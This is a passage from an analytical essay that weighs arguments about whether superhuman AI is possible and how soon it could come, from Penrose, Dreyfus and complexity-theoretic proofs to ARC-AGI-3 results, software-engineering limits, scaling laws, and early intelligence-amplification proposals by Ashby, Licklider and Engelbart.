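Vinge conceded that a Singularity might be impossible if Penrose or Searle was right, but he treated two quite different claims as one. He took both men to be arguing against "machine sapience", and that term may explain why he grouped them, since he imagined such machines as both "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Searle's argument bears on whether they would be awake. Vinge reported that participants in the Thinking Machines workshop generally agreed that minds can exist on something other than biological tissue and that algorithms are central to minds. Penrose and Searle both rejected the second belief, but neither had to reject the first.

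In the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky replied that even if ordinary programs cannot do what brains do, builders might copy the brain or use neurons. Brains are physical objects, so if they depend on some unknown physics, a device that uses the same physics should work too. Penrose's position allows for this. The reply fits Yudkowsky's wider argument that one working method is enough.

This reply is a good argument that superhuman intelligence may be possible, but it weakens Vinge's forecast of when it will arrive. If minds need a process that computers cannot imitate, computers could be a million times faster than the brain without bringing a thinking machine any closer, and nobody has a comparable growth curve for devices made of neurons. So if Penrose is right, Vinge can no longer cite the growth of computing power as a reason to expect superhuman intelligence by 2030.

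### A proof that learning a mind is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and four other cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers accepted what Penrose denied, that human thinking is a form of computation. But they claimed to prove that machine learning cannot in practice reproduce it, because the computing required grows out of all proportion to the task. They concluded that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

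They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free, unbiased examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, present or future, to find a program that fits in her computer's memory. The program only has to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than random picking would, and her method is allowed to fail often. If people might do either of two things in a situation, out of a hundred possible behaviours, random picking succeeds 2 per cent of the time.

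Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the work needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. Here the size is the number of binary digits it takes to describe a situation. The work for an intractable problem may double with every extra digit, so a situation of 300 digits could take around 10⁹⁰ steps. Van Rooij and colleagues tried to show that Ingenia's problem is intractable.

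They did it by connecting her problem to Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. In that problem, one is given examples that each pair a string of digits with a 0 or 1. Either a short, efficient program predicts the second item perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to tell which. Suppose Ingenia had a tractable learning method. One could treat the strings as situations and the 0s and 1s as behaviours, run her method several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best one beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if none did, there would be no perfect program. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in reasonable time, which is impossible, so Ingenia cannot have such a method.

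The proof's weak point is the kind of data Ingenia's method has to handle. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out that the paper describes the examples as human behaviour, while the proof uses examples from any source that a computer can efficiently sample. A method might learn human behaviour very well but fail on the artificial data from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there is no contradiction. If the method has to work on any such source, Ingenia has to learn arbitrary functions from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no method can do this efficiently in general, and that result tells us little about human behaviour.

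Guerzhoy showed that the proof would also rule out tasks machines can already learn. Nothing in it is specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and prove that no machine can learn to label those photographs, which machines have done since 2012. The same proof would rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Such tasks are learnable because they have structure, and human behaviour has plenty of structure too. Someone playing chess, for instance, makes legal moves, which excludes most of the possible data. The networks that first did well on ImageNet also had a design that suited pictures, and a learning method that suits human behaviour might exist too.

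A possible defence of the proof is that people can carry out algorithms that scramble their input so thoroughly that no observer could learn to predict the result, so some human behaviour may be as hard to learn as the artificial data. Guerzhoy doubted that this would make the proof work. People usually work through such algorithms on paper, and a learner that also sees the intermediate steps has a much easier task. A machine also does not have to guess the output of someone's secret code to think as well as people do.

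Van Rooij and colleagues asked Ingenia to learn from any source at all, which may be far harder than learning from people. Their result therefore isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, although they described it as one because they had given her so many advantages. Guerzhoy did not claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable. He agreed with them that nobody has proved human-level machines inevitable, which was one of their main complaints about the AI industry. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper, published his rebuttal in 2026.

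His later taxonomy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced animals that use language. If producing such animals is intractable, and the usual assumptions of complexity theory hold, then their appearance was an exponentially unlikely accident. This counts against a general claim that minds are intractable to produce, but less directly against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not have to copy a given set of human behaviours from examples, which was the task they set Ingenia.

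Even if someone repaired their theorem, that difference would also limit its force against Vinge's forecast. The theorem is about a machine that behaves like people, and a superhuman machine doesn't need to. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov with a method of choosing moves that was nothing like his.

### Testing Dreyfus on unfamiliar puzzles

Dreyfus's objection is the most directly testable by experiment. If programs cannot tell what is relevant without being told, they should fail in new situations where they have no instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of puzzles that comes close to this test. Each is a small game on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and sees what changes. The player must work out the rules and even the goal without any explanation, then apply what they learn on one level to the harder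 levels that follow.

The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two of them finished on their first encounter. Its statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that somebody solved each one, not that an average person would solve them all.

Scores depend on how many moves a player needs compared with a fairly good human player. The ratio is squared, so a machine that takes twice as many moves gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a player who completes only the first, as efficiently as the human player, scores 1/15, or about 7 per cent.

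In March 2026 the best score was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with models from Google, OpenAI and xAI below it. Completing only the introductory level of every game would have scored more than ten times as much. The results are strong evidence for Dreyfus's view, because these systems could write working software but did badly at puzzles simple enough for a child when nobody had told them what to look for.

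The evidence held for about six months, until ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported on 3 September 2026 that the model had scored 62.7 per cent on games the foundation keeps private, at a cost of about $26,000. A machine would get that score if it completed every level with about 26 per cent more moves than the human player, or if it matched the player on roughly five games in eight and failed the rest completely.

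The 62.7 per cent comes from the foundation's standard version of the harness, the software around a model that controls what information it receives and retains. This version lets a model carry forward notes that it selects, and in March the foundation had similarly carried each reply over to the next turn. With a different harness that uses OpenAI's own memory-management tools, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, it beat the human standard on 96 per cent of levels and took about half as many moves as people on average.

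There is a reasonable dispute about which of these figures to use. The foundation worried that a harness could add its designers' intelligence to the model's. For example, with a harness built by outside researchers, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. OpenAI's changes were more general. In July it found that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense old material to make room for new. With these changes, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official leaderboard. People who play these games also remember why they made their last move, so letting a machine do so hardly seems like cheating. The standard figure is better for comparing companies' models because it treats them alike, but the higher figure is at least as relevant for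 testing Dreyfus's claim that programs of any design would fail.

Practice may explain part of the rise. The foundation believed that developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. One sign was that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number for each colour in those puzzles without being told the code. The private games in *ARC-AGI-3* are designed to differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation less useful but doesn't rule it out. However, this explanation is awkward for a follower of Dreyfus, who held that experts get their feel for a situation from thousands of earlier cases. A machine that gets it the same way supports his account of skill but undermines his claim that machines can't have it.

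The games' omissions are a better defence of Dreyfus's view. The designers excluded language, numbers and cultural symbols, and kept only basic notions about objects, space, simple physics and purposeful behaviour. Each game is a closed world that changes only when the player acts. According to Live Science, the organizers themselves cautioned that such puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world, and that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence. Dreyfus had always allowed that machines might do well in small artificial worlds. The results still count heavily against his argument that a program can't find out for itself what matters in a new situation, and against his later view that learning to do so takes a human body. But they are much weaker evidence about whether a program can acquire the know-how that lets someone run a kitchen or calm a frightened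 child.

### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, raises a related engineering objection. He argues that an intelligent agent needs a world model, which predicts how things will change and what the agent's own actions will do, so that it can test a plan before acting. A language model learns to predict text, and LeCun thinks text contains too little information about the physical world for it to learn such a model. He estimates that a four-year-old has already taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed a different design, which would learn to predict the important features of a scene but not every detail. In September, Alliancy (2026) reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to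 human intelligence* that he still did not see language models as a viable path to human-level intelligence.

Guerzhoy classed this as a claim about learning. A large enough network can in principle represent a world model, so the dispute is over whether it can acquire one from text alone. The puzzle results are some evidence against LeCun, because a player has to build a model of each game from what it observes, and Astra evidently does. But he may be right about the systems he first criticized. *ARC-AGI-3* noted that models trained only to predict text still did poorly in March 2026 even on the foundation's oldest and easiest puzzles, and that progress came once developers got models to reason at length before answering. The systems now called language models have had much training beyond text prediction.

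A grid of coloured cells is also a much simpler world than a kitchen, where objects slip, spill and block one another from view, so good scores on these games do not show whether such systems can learn to predict physical events. If they can't, developers will need something like LeCun's design, and human-level machines will probably take longer. LeCun still expects such machines to arrive, and to run on computers.

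## Could software improve as fast as hardware?

Even if some program can match a human mind, somebody has to produce it, and a faster computer only runs existing programs faster. Chislenko therefore thought a millionfold gain in computing might produce only "a lot of very fast insects". Anything cleverer would require better design methods, which slow human designers would have to invent or some automatic process would have to evolve. He had hopes for genetic algorithms, which breed programs by copying the best ones with random changes. But he expected them to be of limited use where each trial takes a long time, as with a spacecraft's controls, or where a bad trial could kill somebody.

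Faster hardware can make the same program more capable. A chess program looks ahead by trying moves, then the possible replies, and so on. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, but with good methods for discarding hopeless lines, a program has to examine only about six times as many positions to look one move further ahead, counting each side's moves separately. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore look about four moves further ahead, and one a million times faster about eight. A few extra moves can decide a match, so the program may become a much better player. But the gain in lookahead is tiny compared with the increase in speed, and chess is an easy case, because the program already contains the rules and can detect a win.

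### Why large programs are hard to build

In the 1980s many companies built expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying if-then rules collected from human experts. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, explained why these systems stopped growing in *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II* (1996). At around 2,500 to 3,000 rules, he said, an expert system becomes extremely hard to maintain as the world changes, because nobody can easily tell whether a new rule is consistent with the rest. Systems with a few hundred rules worked and were useful, but one that anyone could keep extending indefinitely never appeared.

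Part of the trouble is that any rule may conflict with any other. A set of 300 rules has about 45,000 pairs to check, and a set of 3,000 has about 4.5 million. A computer can compare the pairs quickly, but someone who knows the subject has to decide which of two conflicting rules is out of date.

Brooks cited no survey for his figure, so it is best read as an experienced engineer's rule of thumb. He also cited the poor state of speech and handwriting recognition as evidence that AI had achieved little for the money. Phones now routinely do both, largely because researchers stopped writing rules by hand and trained networks on examples instead. His evidence is therefore strong against building a mind from hand-written rules but much weaker against other methods.

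Brooks had made a more general argument in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, which divides the difficulty of programming into two parts. Accidental complexity comes from the tools, such as awkward languages and slow machines. Essential complexity belongs to the task, and any correct program has to deal with it. For example, a payroll program must handle every tax rule and pension agreement, however elegant its programming language.

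Faster computers and better languages reduce only the accidental part. If that part takes up half of a programmer's time, eliminating it doubles her output. A tenfold gain is possible only if it takes up at least nine-tenths. Brooks thought programmers had already removed most of it, and he predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within ten years.

In his later lecture, Brooks gave a reason why study may not simplify the essential part. Physicists who find a complicated phenomenon keep studying it because they trust that a unified law underlies it. Programmers have no such assurance, he said, because their requirements come from many people who chose independently.

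It is doubtful whether Brooks's argument applies to intelligence. He was thinking of things such as operating systems and computer networks, which are arbitrary because people made them that way. Nobody decided how a mind has to work, and a fairly short set of instructions may be enough to produce one. If so, building an intelligent machine could involve much less essential complexity than running a national tax office.

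### Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law

In his 1998 reply to More, Vinge imagined a failure in which software never catches up with hardware, and he made up a law to describe it. Moore's Law is the observation that chip makers double the number of components on a chip about every two years. Vinge's law, "Murphy's Counterpoint" to Moore's Law, is that the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power, so each doubling of that power raises the maximum by the same fixed amount.

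Suppose computers double in power every year, each doubling adds one point to the effectiveness of the best program, and the program starts with 20 points. After ten years, computers are about a thousand times more powerful and the program has 30 points. After twenty years, computers are about a million times more powerful and the program has doubled its score to 40. Doubling it again to 80 takes another forty years and another trillionfold increase in computing power.

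Vinge did not claim that the Counterpoint was true, and he called his own wording a bungle because it gave no way to measure effectiveness. In the example, the program doubles its score in twenty years only because it started with 20 points, and the Counterpoint doesn't specify a starting score. Even under the Counterpoint, software could eventually overtake people if they stay roughly as clever as they are, because a logarithm grows slowly but never stops. How long that takes depends on how large each fixed step of improvement is, and the Counterpoint doesn't give that size either.

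In Vinge's scenario, every attempt to build a very large system ends in disaster, and the Y2K problem is the first famous case. Many old programs could not handle dates after 1999. January 2000 brought few serious failures, though only after an expensive repair effort. Vinge had used a similar idea in stories where technical progress runs out after a few hundred years and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams".

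Vinge thought more software disasters would prove little, since some would also happen on the way to the Singularity. Progress in programming methods would be a better guide. If people kept treating the creation of systems as "software engineering", with deterministic methods, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If builders of very powerful systems began to use non-deterministic, biological methods, the Singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years animal terms might be the best way to describe the most powerful systems. He expected people to accept animal unpredictability even where lives were at stake, because biological methods would probably be the more reliable way to build an extremely large system. He said people had relied on animals in such cases before, citing Lassie.

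Trained neural networks fit this description well. Their connection strengths start out random, and after training their makers have to test them to find out what they can do. Some researchers study the finished networks roughly as biologists study organisms, as in Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Vinge's timing was also fairly good, since ten to fifteen years from 1998 is 2008 to 2013, and neural networks made their breakthrough in labelling photographs in 2012.

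Neural networks only partly fit Vinge's picture of people growing large systems instead of engineering them. So far, developers grow one component, the trained network, and engineer the rest. Engineers still write conventional programs to train these networks and keep thousands of processors working together. When a trained model writes software, it mostly produces ordinary code, which fails in the usual ways. But the trained network provides the system's intelligence, so it matters most for Vinge's forecast.

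### Lanier's complaint and Kurzweil's reply

In *One Half a Manifesto*, computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) called it the "Great Shame of computer science" that people don't seem to write software much better as computers get much faster. If anything, he saw a reverse Moore's Law, in which programs become slower and more bloated until they use up whatever the hardware makers provide.

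His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. Ten years earlier the job had taken about an hour, but on his new, far faster laptop it ran overnight. He had more files, and for many methods the work grows faster than the amount of data. If the number of steps grows with the square of the number of items, a thousand times the data means a million times the steps, and a computer that is a thousand times faster still takes a thousand times as long. The parts of a machine also improve at different rates, and in this case disk capacity had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read disks.

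Lanier blamed most of the rest on brittleness. "Software breaks before it bends," he wrote, so one small mismatch between two pieces of code can stop a whole system. Large programs accumulate old code that nobody dares to remove, and programmers in a hurry take shortcuts that make the next programmer's job harder. If hardware kept improving while software stayed mediocre, he expected a "planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would work to keep the computers running.

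He did not know whether human error explained all this or whether the difficulty was intrinsic to software, but biology gave him some reason to suspect the latter. Germs quickly become resistant to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls, and he thought the same trade-off held in computing, where any layer that can change fast can't change very much. He used this argument against colleagues who imagined running a neural network on an ordinary operating system and waiting for Moore's Law to make it big enough to have an insight and rewrite the operating system. Their idea looks more plausible now than he made it sound. Networks have become enormous, largely because computing got cheaper, and they do write software.

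Kurzweil (2001) replied in *One Half of an Argument*, accusing Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", which means being so absorbed in today's difficulties that one misses the longer trend. He said that in 1985, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome could not believe that anyone would finish it in fifteen years. The warning is fair, but he chose the example after it had turned out well, and engineers have also been pessimistic about things that then failed.

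Kurzweil did better on the details. He said that programs respond slowly because users keep asking them to do more, and that anyone who thinks the old ones were better should try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. Some complex software, such as the programs that land aircraft, hardly ever fails. In 1985, a $5,000 speech recognition program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and needed five minutes. Users were getting far more for their money, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better programming and how much from faster processors, which is what he and Lanier disagreed about.

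For programming alone, he estimated that productivity doubled about every six years, compared with about every year for the price-performance of processors. He said three or four of his people could do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. That implies roughly a tenfold gain over the 25 years, or a doubling every seven or eight years, which is close to his estimate.

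Kurzweil offered this as a rebuttal, but in it he concedes a good deal to Lanier. The table compares Kurzweil's estimate with Vinge's Counterpoint, using the earlier example of a program that starts with 20 points.

| Years | Power of computers | Effectiveness of software under the Counterpoint | Productivity of programmers on Kurzweil's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 times | 1.5 times | 3 times |
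| 20 | 1 million times | 2 times | 10 times |
| 30 | 1 billion times | 2.5 times | 32 times |

The last two columns measure different things, since a productive programmer may write mediocre software. But Kurzweil agreed that software lagged far behind hardware, and by his own figures the gap would keep widening. If people had to write the code for a mind line by line, a 32-fold gain in thirty years would be weak support for a forecast of superhuman intelligence.

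Kurzweil worked on pattern recognition, where programmers used neural networks and other self-organizing methods. He said these methods could make a system more complex without making it as brittle as one built from explicit logic, and he thought the brain worked the same way. He estimated that the human genome, with repetitions removed, holds 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. A list of the brain's connections would take about a million times as much information as the genome contains, so the genome can't specify each connection. It must specify processes that start with a lot of randomness and organize themselves as the person interacts with the world.

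This argument is a good reply to Brooks, because it suggests that the essential complexity of a learning system can be small even when the system learns a vast amount. It is weaker evidence of how long people will need to find such a system. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human genome, and a short set of instructions can be as hard to discover as a long one. The genome also works only inside a living cell that can already read it, so the byte count leaves out part of the instructions.

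Developments over the next two decades supported Kurzweil on method. Lanier had complained that more than a decade of work on evolving programs had done nothing for software in general, but neural networks, which were also on Kurzweil's list, later did a great deal. Kurzweil was less right about where the design would come from. He called reverse engineering the brain a critical source of knowledge, though not the only route, and thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all its several hundred regions within thirty years. Developers built today's language models without such detailed models of the brain.

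### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked the plan to learn from the brain in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*, "The Singularity Isn't Near". By then Kurzweil had set the date at 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, they argued, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves did not expect any of these approaches to succeed before 2045.

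They called their main reason the "complexity brake". Kurzweil assumed that knowledge of the brain would accumulate faster and faster, but they thought each discovery would make the next one harder, because it would reveal more that needed explaining. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* highlighted their argument that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together, and that the same was true of a map of the brain.

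In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. Kurzweil said he had written the book to answer critics of his earlier work, including those who thought "software is stuck in the mud". He repeated his argument from the genome and cited a finding by the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, a 43-millionfold improvement. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

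In this case software improved faster than hardware. A factor of 43,000 in fifteen years is a doubling roughly every year, compared with every 18 months for the computers. But this is only one benchmark, and Kurzweil chose one that favored his argument. Mathematicians can also state the benchmark problem exactly and check a solution, so they could tell at once when one algorithm beat another. Brooks and Lanier were talking about software for which nobody can define success exactly. Both sides can therefore be right about their own cases, and whether software for thinking can improve quickly depends partly on whether anyone can define thinking as a problem with measurable results.

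Training does this, at least in part. A computer can score billions of a language model's predictions about text without anyone having to define intelligence. Developers took the third of Allen and Greaves's routes and built something from scratch, with little of the understanding the two men had expected them to need. The complexity brake may still hold in neuroscience, but it is a limited objection to a method that gets results before anyone can explain them. It may apply again when people want to know why a trained network did what it did.

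In a less well-known objection, the software tester James Bach predicted on his website Satisfice in 2007 that a "Complexity Barrier" would defeat the Singularity. He argued that a master program able to redesign itself would need an even more masterful program to debug it, and that program would need another. But people often find faults in work that they couldn't have done themselves. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess can see that a program has lost, and the programmer can try a change and see whether it loses less often. Bach's argument is stronger where failures are rare or hard to recognize, because then there is little to test against.

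### Logarithmic returns in practice

In Vinge's account, programmers would run into the Counterpoint if they kept to deterministic methods but escape it if they adopted biological ones. The outcome has been somewhere in between, because developers adopted the biological methods and the returns to computing power still look roughly logarithmic.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly but slowly as developers use more computing to train it. Ten times the computing cuts the error by only about a tenth. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed more broadly in his essay *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This is very nearly Murphy's Counterpoint. Altman did not say how to measure intelligence, just as Vinge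 had not said how to measure effectiveness. Altman was not troubled by the logarithm because he thought each steady gain in intelligence would be worth far more than the last. He was raising billions of dollars to buy more computers, and his company needed investors to believe this economic claim.

Progress has nevertheless been faster than the Counterpoint suggests, and better chips can't be the main reason. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they become only about a quarter faster in six months. In roughly that time in 2026, the best score on the *ARC-AGI-3* puzzles rose from almost nothing to well over half. Developers may have spent much more on computing, but better methods probably account for a good part of the rise. OpenAI's gains from changing what its model could remember required no better hardware.

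A test score can also jump when the underlying ability has grown only a little. A player who can't quite work out a game's rules scores close to zero, but a slightly better player may finish every level. Rapid gains on a test are therefore compatible with logarithmic returns, as they are in chess, where looking a few moves further ahead can turn regular losses into regular wins.

These findings about scaling describe what happens when developers add computing but keep much the same method. The Counterpoint makes a stronger claim, because it sets a limit on the best possible software, and measurements of today's methods can't establish such a limit. But the claim does describe what developers would face if they ran out of new ideas. If each equal step forward takes ten times the computing, five steps take 100,000 times as much, or about 25 years of hardware progress at a doubling every 18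 months. Companies can get there sooner by buying more machines, but they can't keep multiplying their budgets by ten.

Evidence about ordinary software fits Brooks's argument better. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Brooks's arithmetic could explain the gap. If writing code had made up about 36 per cent of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30 per cent. Even if writing code took no time, releases would rise by only about 56 per cent, because people would still have to decide what a program should do, check that it does it, and make it work with other systems.

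The calculation is rough, since 180 per cent is the top of a range and more activity doesn't necessarily mean faster work. The downloads are harder to interpret, because users don't get more time to try new programs when programmers speed up. But the gap between activity and releases is a good reason not to use the amount of code machines write as a measure of how fast software is improving. The gap is weaker evidence against Vinge's forecast, because a machine that could also decide what to build and judge whether it worked would speed up the rest of the job too. Such a machine, though, would already be doing much of the thinking that Brooks regarded as the essential part.

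## Is it easier to amplify human intelligence than to build a machine that thinks alone?

If thinking is the hard part of building a mind, engineers could leave it to people and build machines that help them. Vinge called this approach, intelligence amplification (IA), "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than unaided AI. The idea was almost forty years old by 1993, and the people who developed it disagreed about how much of the thinking the machine would do.

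### Ashby and intelligence as selection

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who studied how machines and organisms regulate themselves, made an early and detailed proposal for amplifying intelligence in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956). Intelligence tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, so he thought it hopeless to wait for a new Archimedes to solve problems that had become too hard for everyone. He compared this to the Romans' need for physical strength. Breeding stronger slaves would not have helped them much, but a modern workman commands a thousand horsepower with muscles that supply only about a tenth of one. If a device multiplied intelligence by the same factor of ten thousand, Ashby wrote, its user would have an IQ of a million.

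That figure is only an illustration, because IQ ranks people against one another and isn't a quantity that a machine could multiply. Ashby's real argument depends on his view that intelligence is the power to select. He thought it was easy to produce answers, since a child doodling symbols for long enough will write a correct equation. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code, spell out one particular 13-symbol equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. The child becomes a mathematician by learning to leave out the wrong equations.

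Ashby answered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select by arguing that selection can happen in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve separates the stones from the soil. Ashby measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. If he knows two plumbers and decides to ring one, he makes a one-bit choice. His secretary then selects the same plumber from a much larger set when she finds his number among the 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits.

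For a harder problem, a person would state the conditions that a solution has to meet. Ashby's example was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and more than £500 a year for every family. The machine would then try different arrangements until one met the conditions. He had already built a small device on this principle, the Homeostat. It had four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another, and four needles that were supposed to stay centred. When the needles drifted, the device took new settings from a table of random numbers until the needles settled. The table supplied about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby had not worked out in advance which would work.

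This method can take too long. Ashby estimated that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to find the best next two moves in a chess position. He expected many real problems to be easier because people can solve them in parts. Suppose an answer has a thousand components with 100 possible values each. Trying every combination would take 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, which no computer could finish. If each component can be settled separately, 100,000 trials are enough, which would take little more than a day at one a second. Ashby had some reason to think that social and economic problems can be divided like this, but he admitted that nobody had explored the question properly. Many may not be divisible, since a wage policy that works at one level of investment can fail at another.

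He also pointed out that a search goes much faster when small changes have small effects, because the searcher can keep moving in the direction of improvement. Developers of neural networks now rely on this. They decide how to score the network, and training raises the score in small steps. That division of labour is very close to Ashby's, but most people would call the result AI.

Ashby's machine was never a clear case of IA. Its user states a goal and waits. This makes it unlike a bulldozer, to which TIME's *Science* column compared it, because a bulldozer's engine amplifies the muscles of a driver who steers the whole time. In defining the device, Krippendorff noted that its designer need not know the full range of alternatives it chooses among. An editor who reprinted the paper in a chapter called *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* concluded that a machine could show more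 intelligence than its designer, and mentioned a program that had just beaten the world backgammon champion. Ashby gave later advocates of IA their name for it, but his argument supports unaided AI at least as well as it supports IA.

### A partnership for the time being

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, wanted people to stay involved. Licklider (1960) took the title *Man-Computer Symbiosis* from partnerships such as that between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, where neither can thrive without the other. People would set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and handle rare situations that no programmer had foreseen. Computers would search, calculate, plot graphs and run simulations, quickly enough that a person could think with one as he would with a colleague.

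He expected this to help because of what he found when he tracked his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, and no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. It took several hours to convert the figures to a common form and then a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

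If a computer had done all of this preparation instantly, Licklider could have finished his work nearly seven times as fast. That would be an enormous gain, but he could not have gone any faster without speeding up the remaining 15 per cent, which he would still do with the same mind at the same speed. He would fall short even of weak superhumanity, in which the thinking itself is faster. A computer might also have led him to better problems, a benefit this calculation leaves out, because he was embarrassed to find that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical effort it would take. He knew that his record of his own habits was a poor sample, though many researchers would probably recognize the pattern.

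Licklider thought it best not to argue with AI enthusiasts, and conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Before then, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

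That range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but Licklider did expect IA to come first, because it is easier, and AI to overtake it later. He also described a less attractive arrangement that already existed in some large military and industrial systems. Their designers had tried to automate everything and failed, so they kept people for the functions they could not feasibly automate. He did not count this as symbiosis, because those people were there more to help the machine than to get help from it.

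### Engelbart's system of tools and habits

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, considered the person's side of the partnership in more detail. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) treats a capable person as one part of a system. The other parts are artifacts, such as pencils and computers; language, including concepts and symbols; methodology, or the procedures people use to organize their work; and the training that makes people good at using all of these.

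He believed that an improvement in one part makes it worth changing the others. For example, he imagined that an easier way to copy text could change how a writer planned her work. Her writing machine would have a pen-like reader that could copy passages from old drafts into a new one, much as a word processor does today. She could begin by writing down thoughts in any order and then rearrange them quickly, which would let her attempt a more complicated argument. She could also keep special files that fed into everything she was working on, and these would allow procedures that had been too much trouble before.

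Engelbart also tried the reverse experiment and tied a pencil to a brick. Writing with it was slower and less precise, anyone who hurried had to write larger, and an untrained hand soon tired. He asked how civilization would have developed if no better writing tool had been possible. Commerce and government would probably have kept their records very differently, and few people would have written long, careful arguments.

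Engelbart's experiment with a pencil tied to a brick shows that tools affect what people attempt, but it only tests what happens when a tool gets worse. A pencil half the usual weight would not improve anyone's essays. Better tools help with thinking only when the old ones were holding the thinker back, and the experiment doesn't show how often that is true. Engelbart said that no existing theory could evaluate the whole system, which is why he called for an experimental research programme.

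Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier" because he did not hope to make people themselves cleverer. He accepted it after deciding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person, tools and methods. On this view, amplification began long before computers and includes skills such as reading and long division.

That makes it harder to say when IA has produced something superhuman. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation "could probably max any written intelligence test in existence". But this team of person and computer is superhuman only compared with people who take the test without a computer. The best thinkers have always worked with books, notation and colleagues, so a superhuman team has to outperform people who have those as well.

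### Vinge's head start

Engelbart had explained how amplification might work, and Vinge added a reason to expect it to be easier than AI: "In humans, the hardest development problems have already been solved." Humans have evolved brains that can see, speak and learn. Someone amplifying human intelligence can build on those abilities, whereas he thought an AI researcher would first have to find out what people really are and then build machines that are all of that. He mentioned a precedent that he called conjectural, the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals. He also cited the biologist Lynn Margulis, who had argued that mutually beneficial partnerships are a great driving force in evolution.

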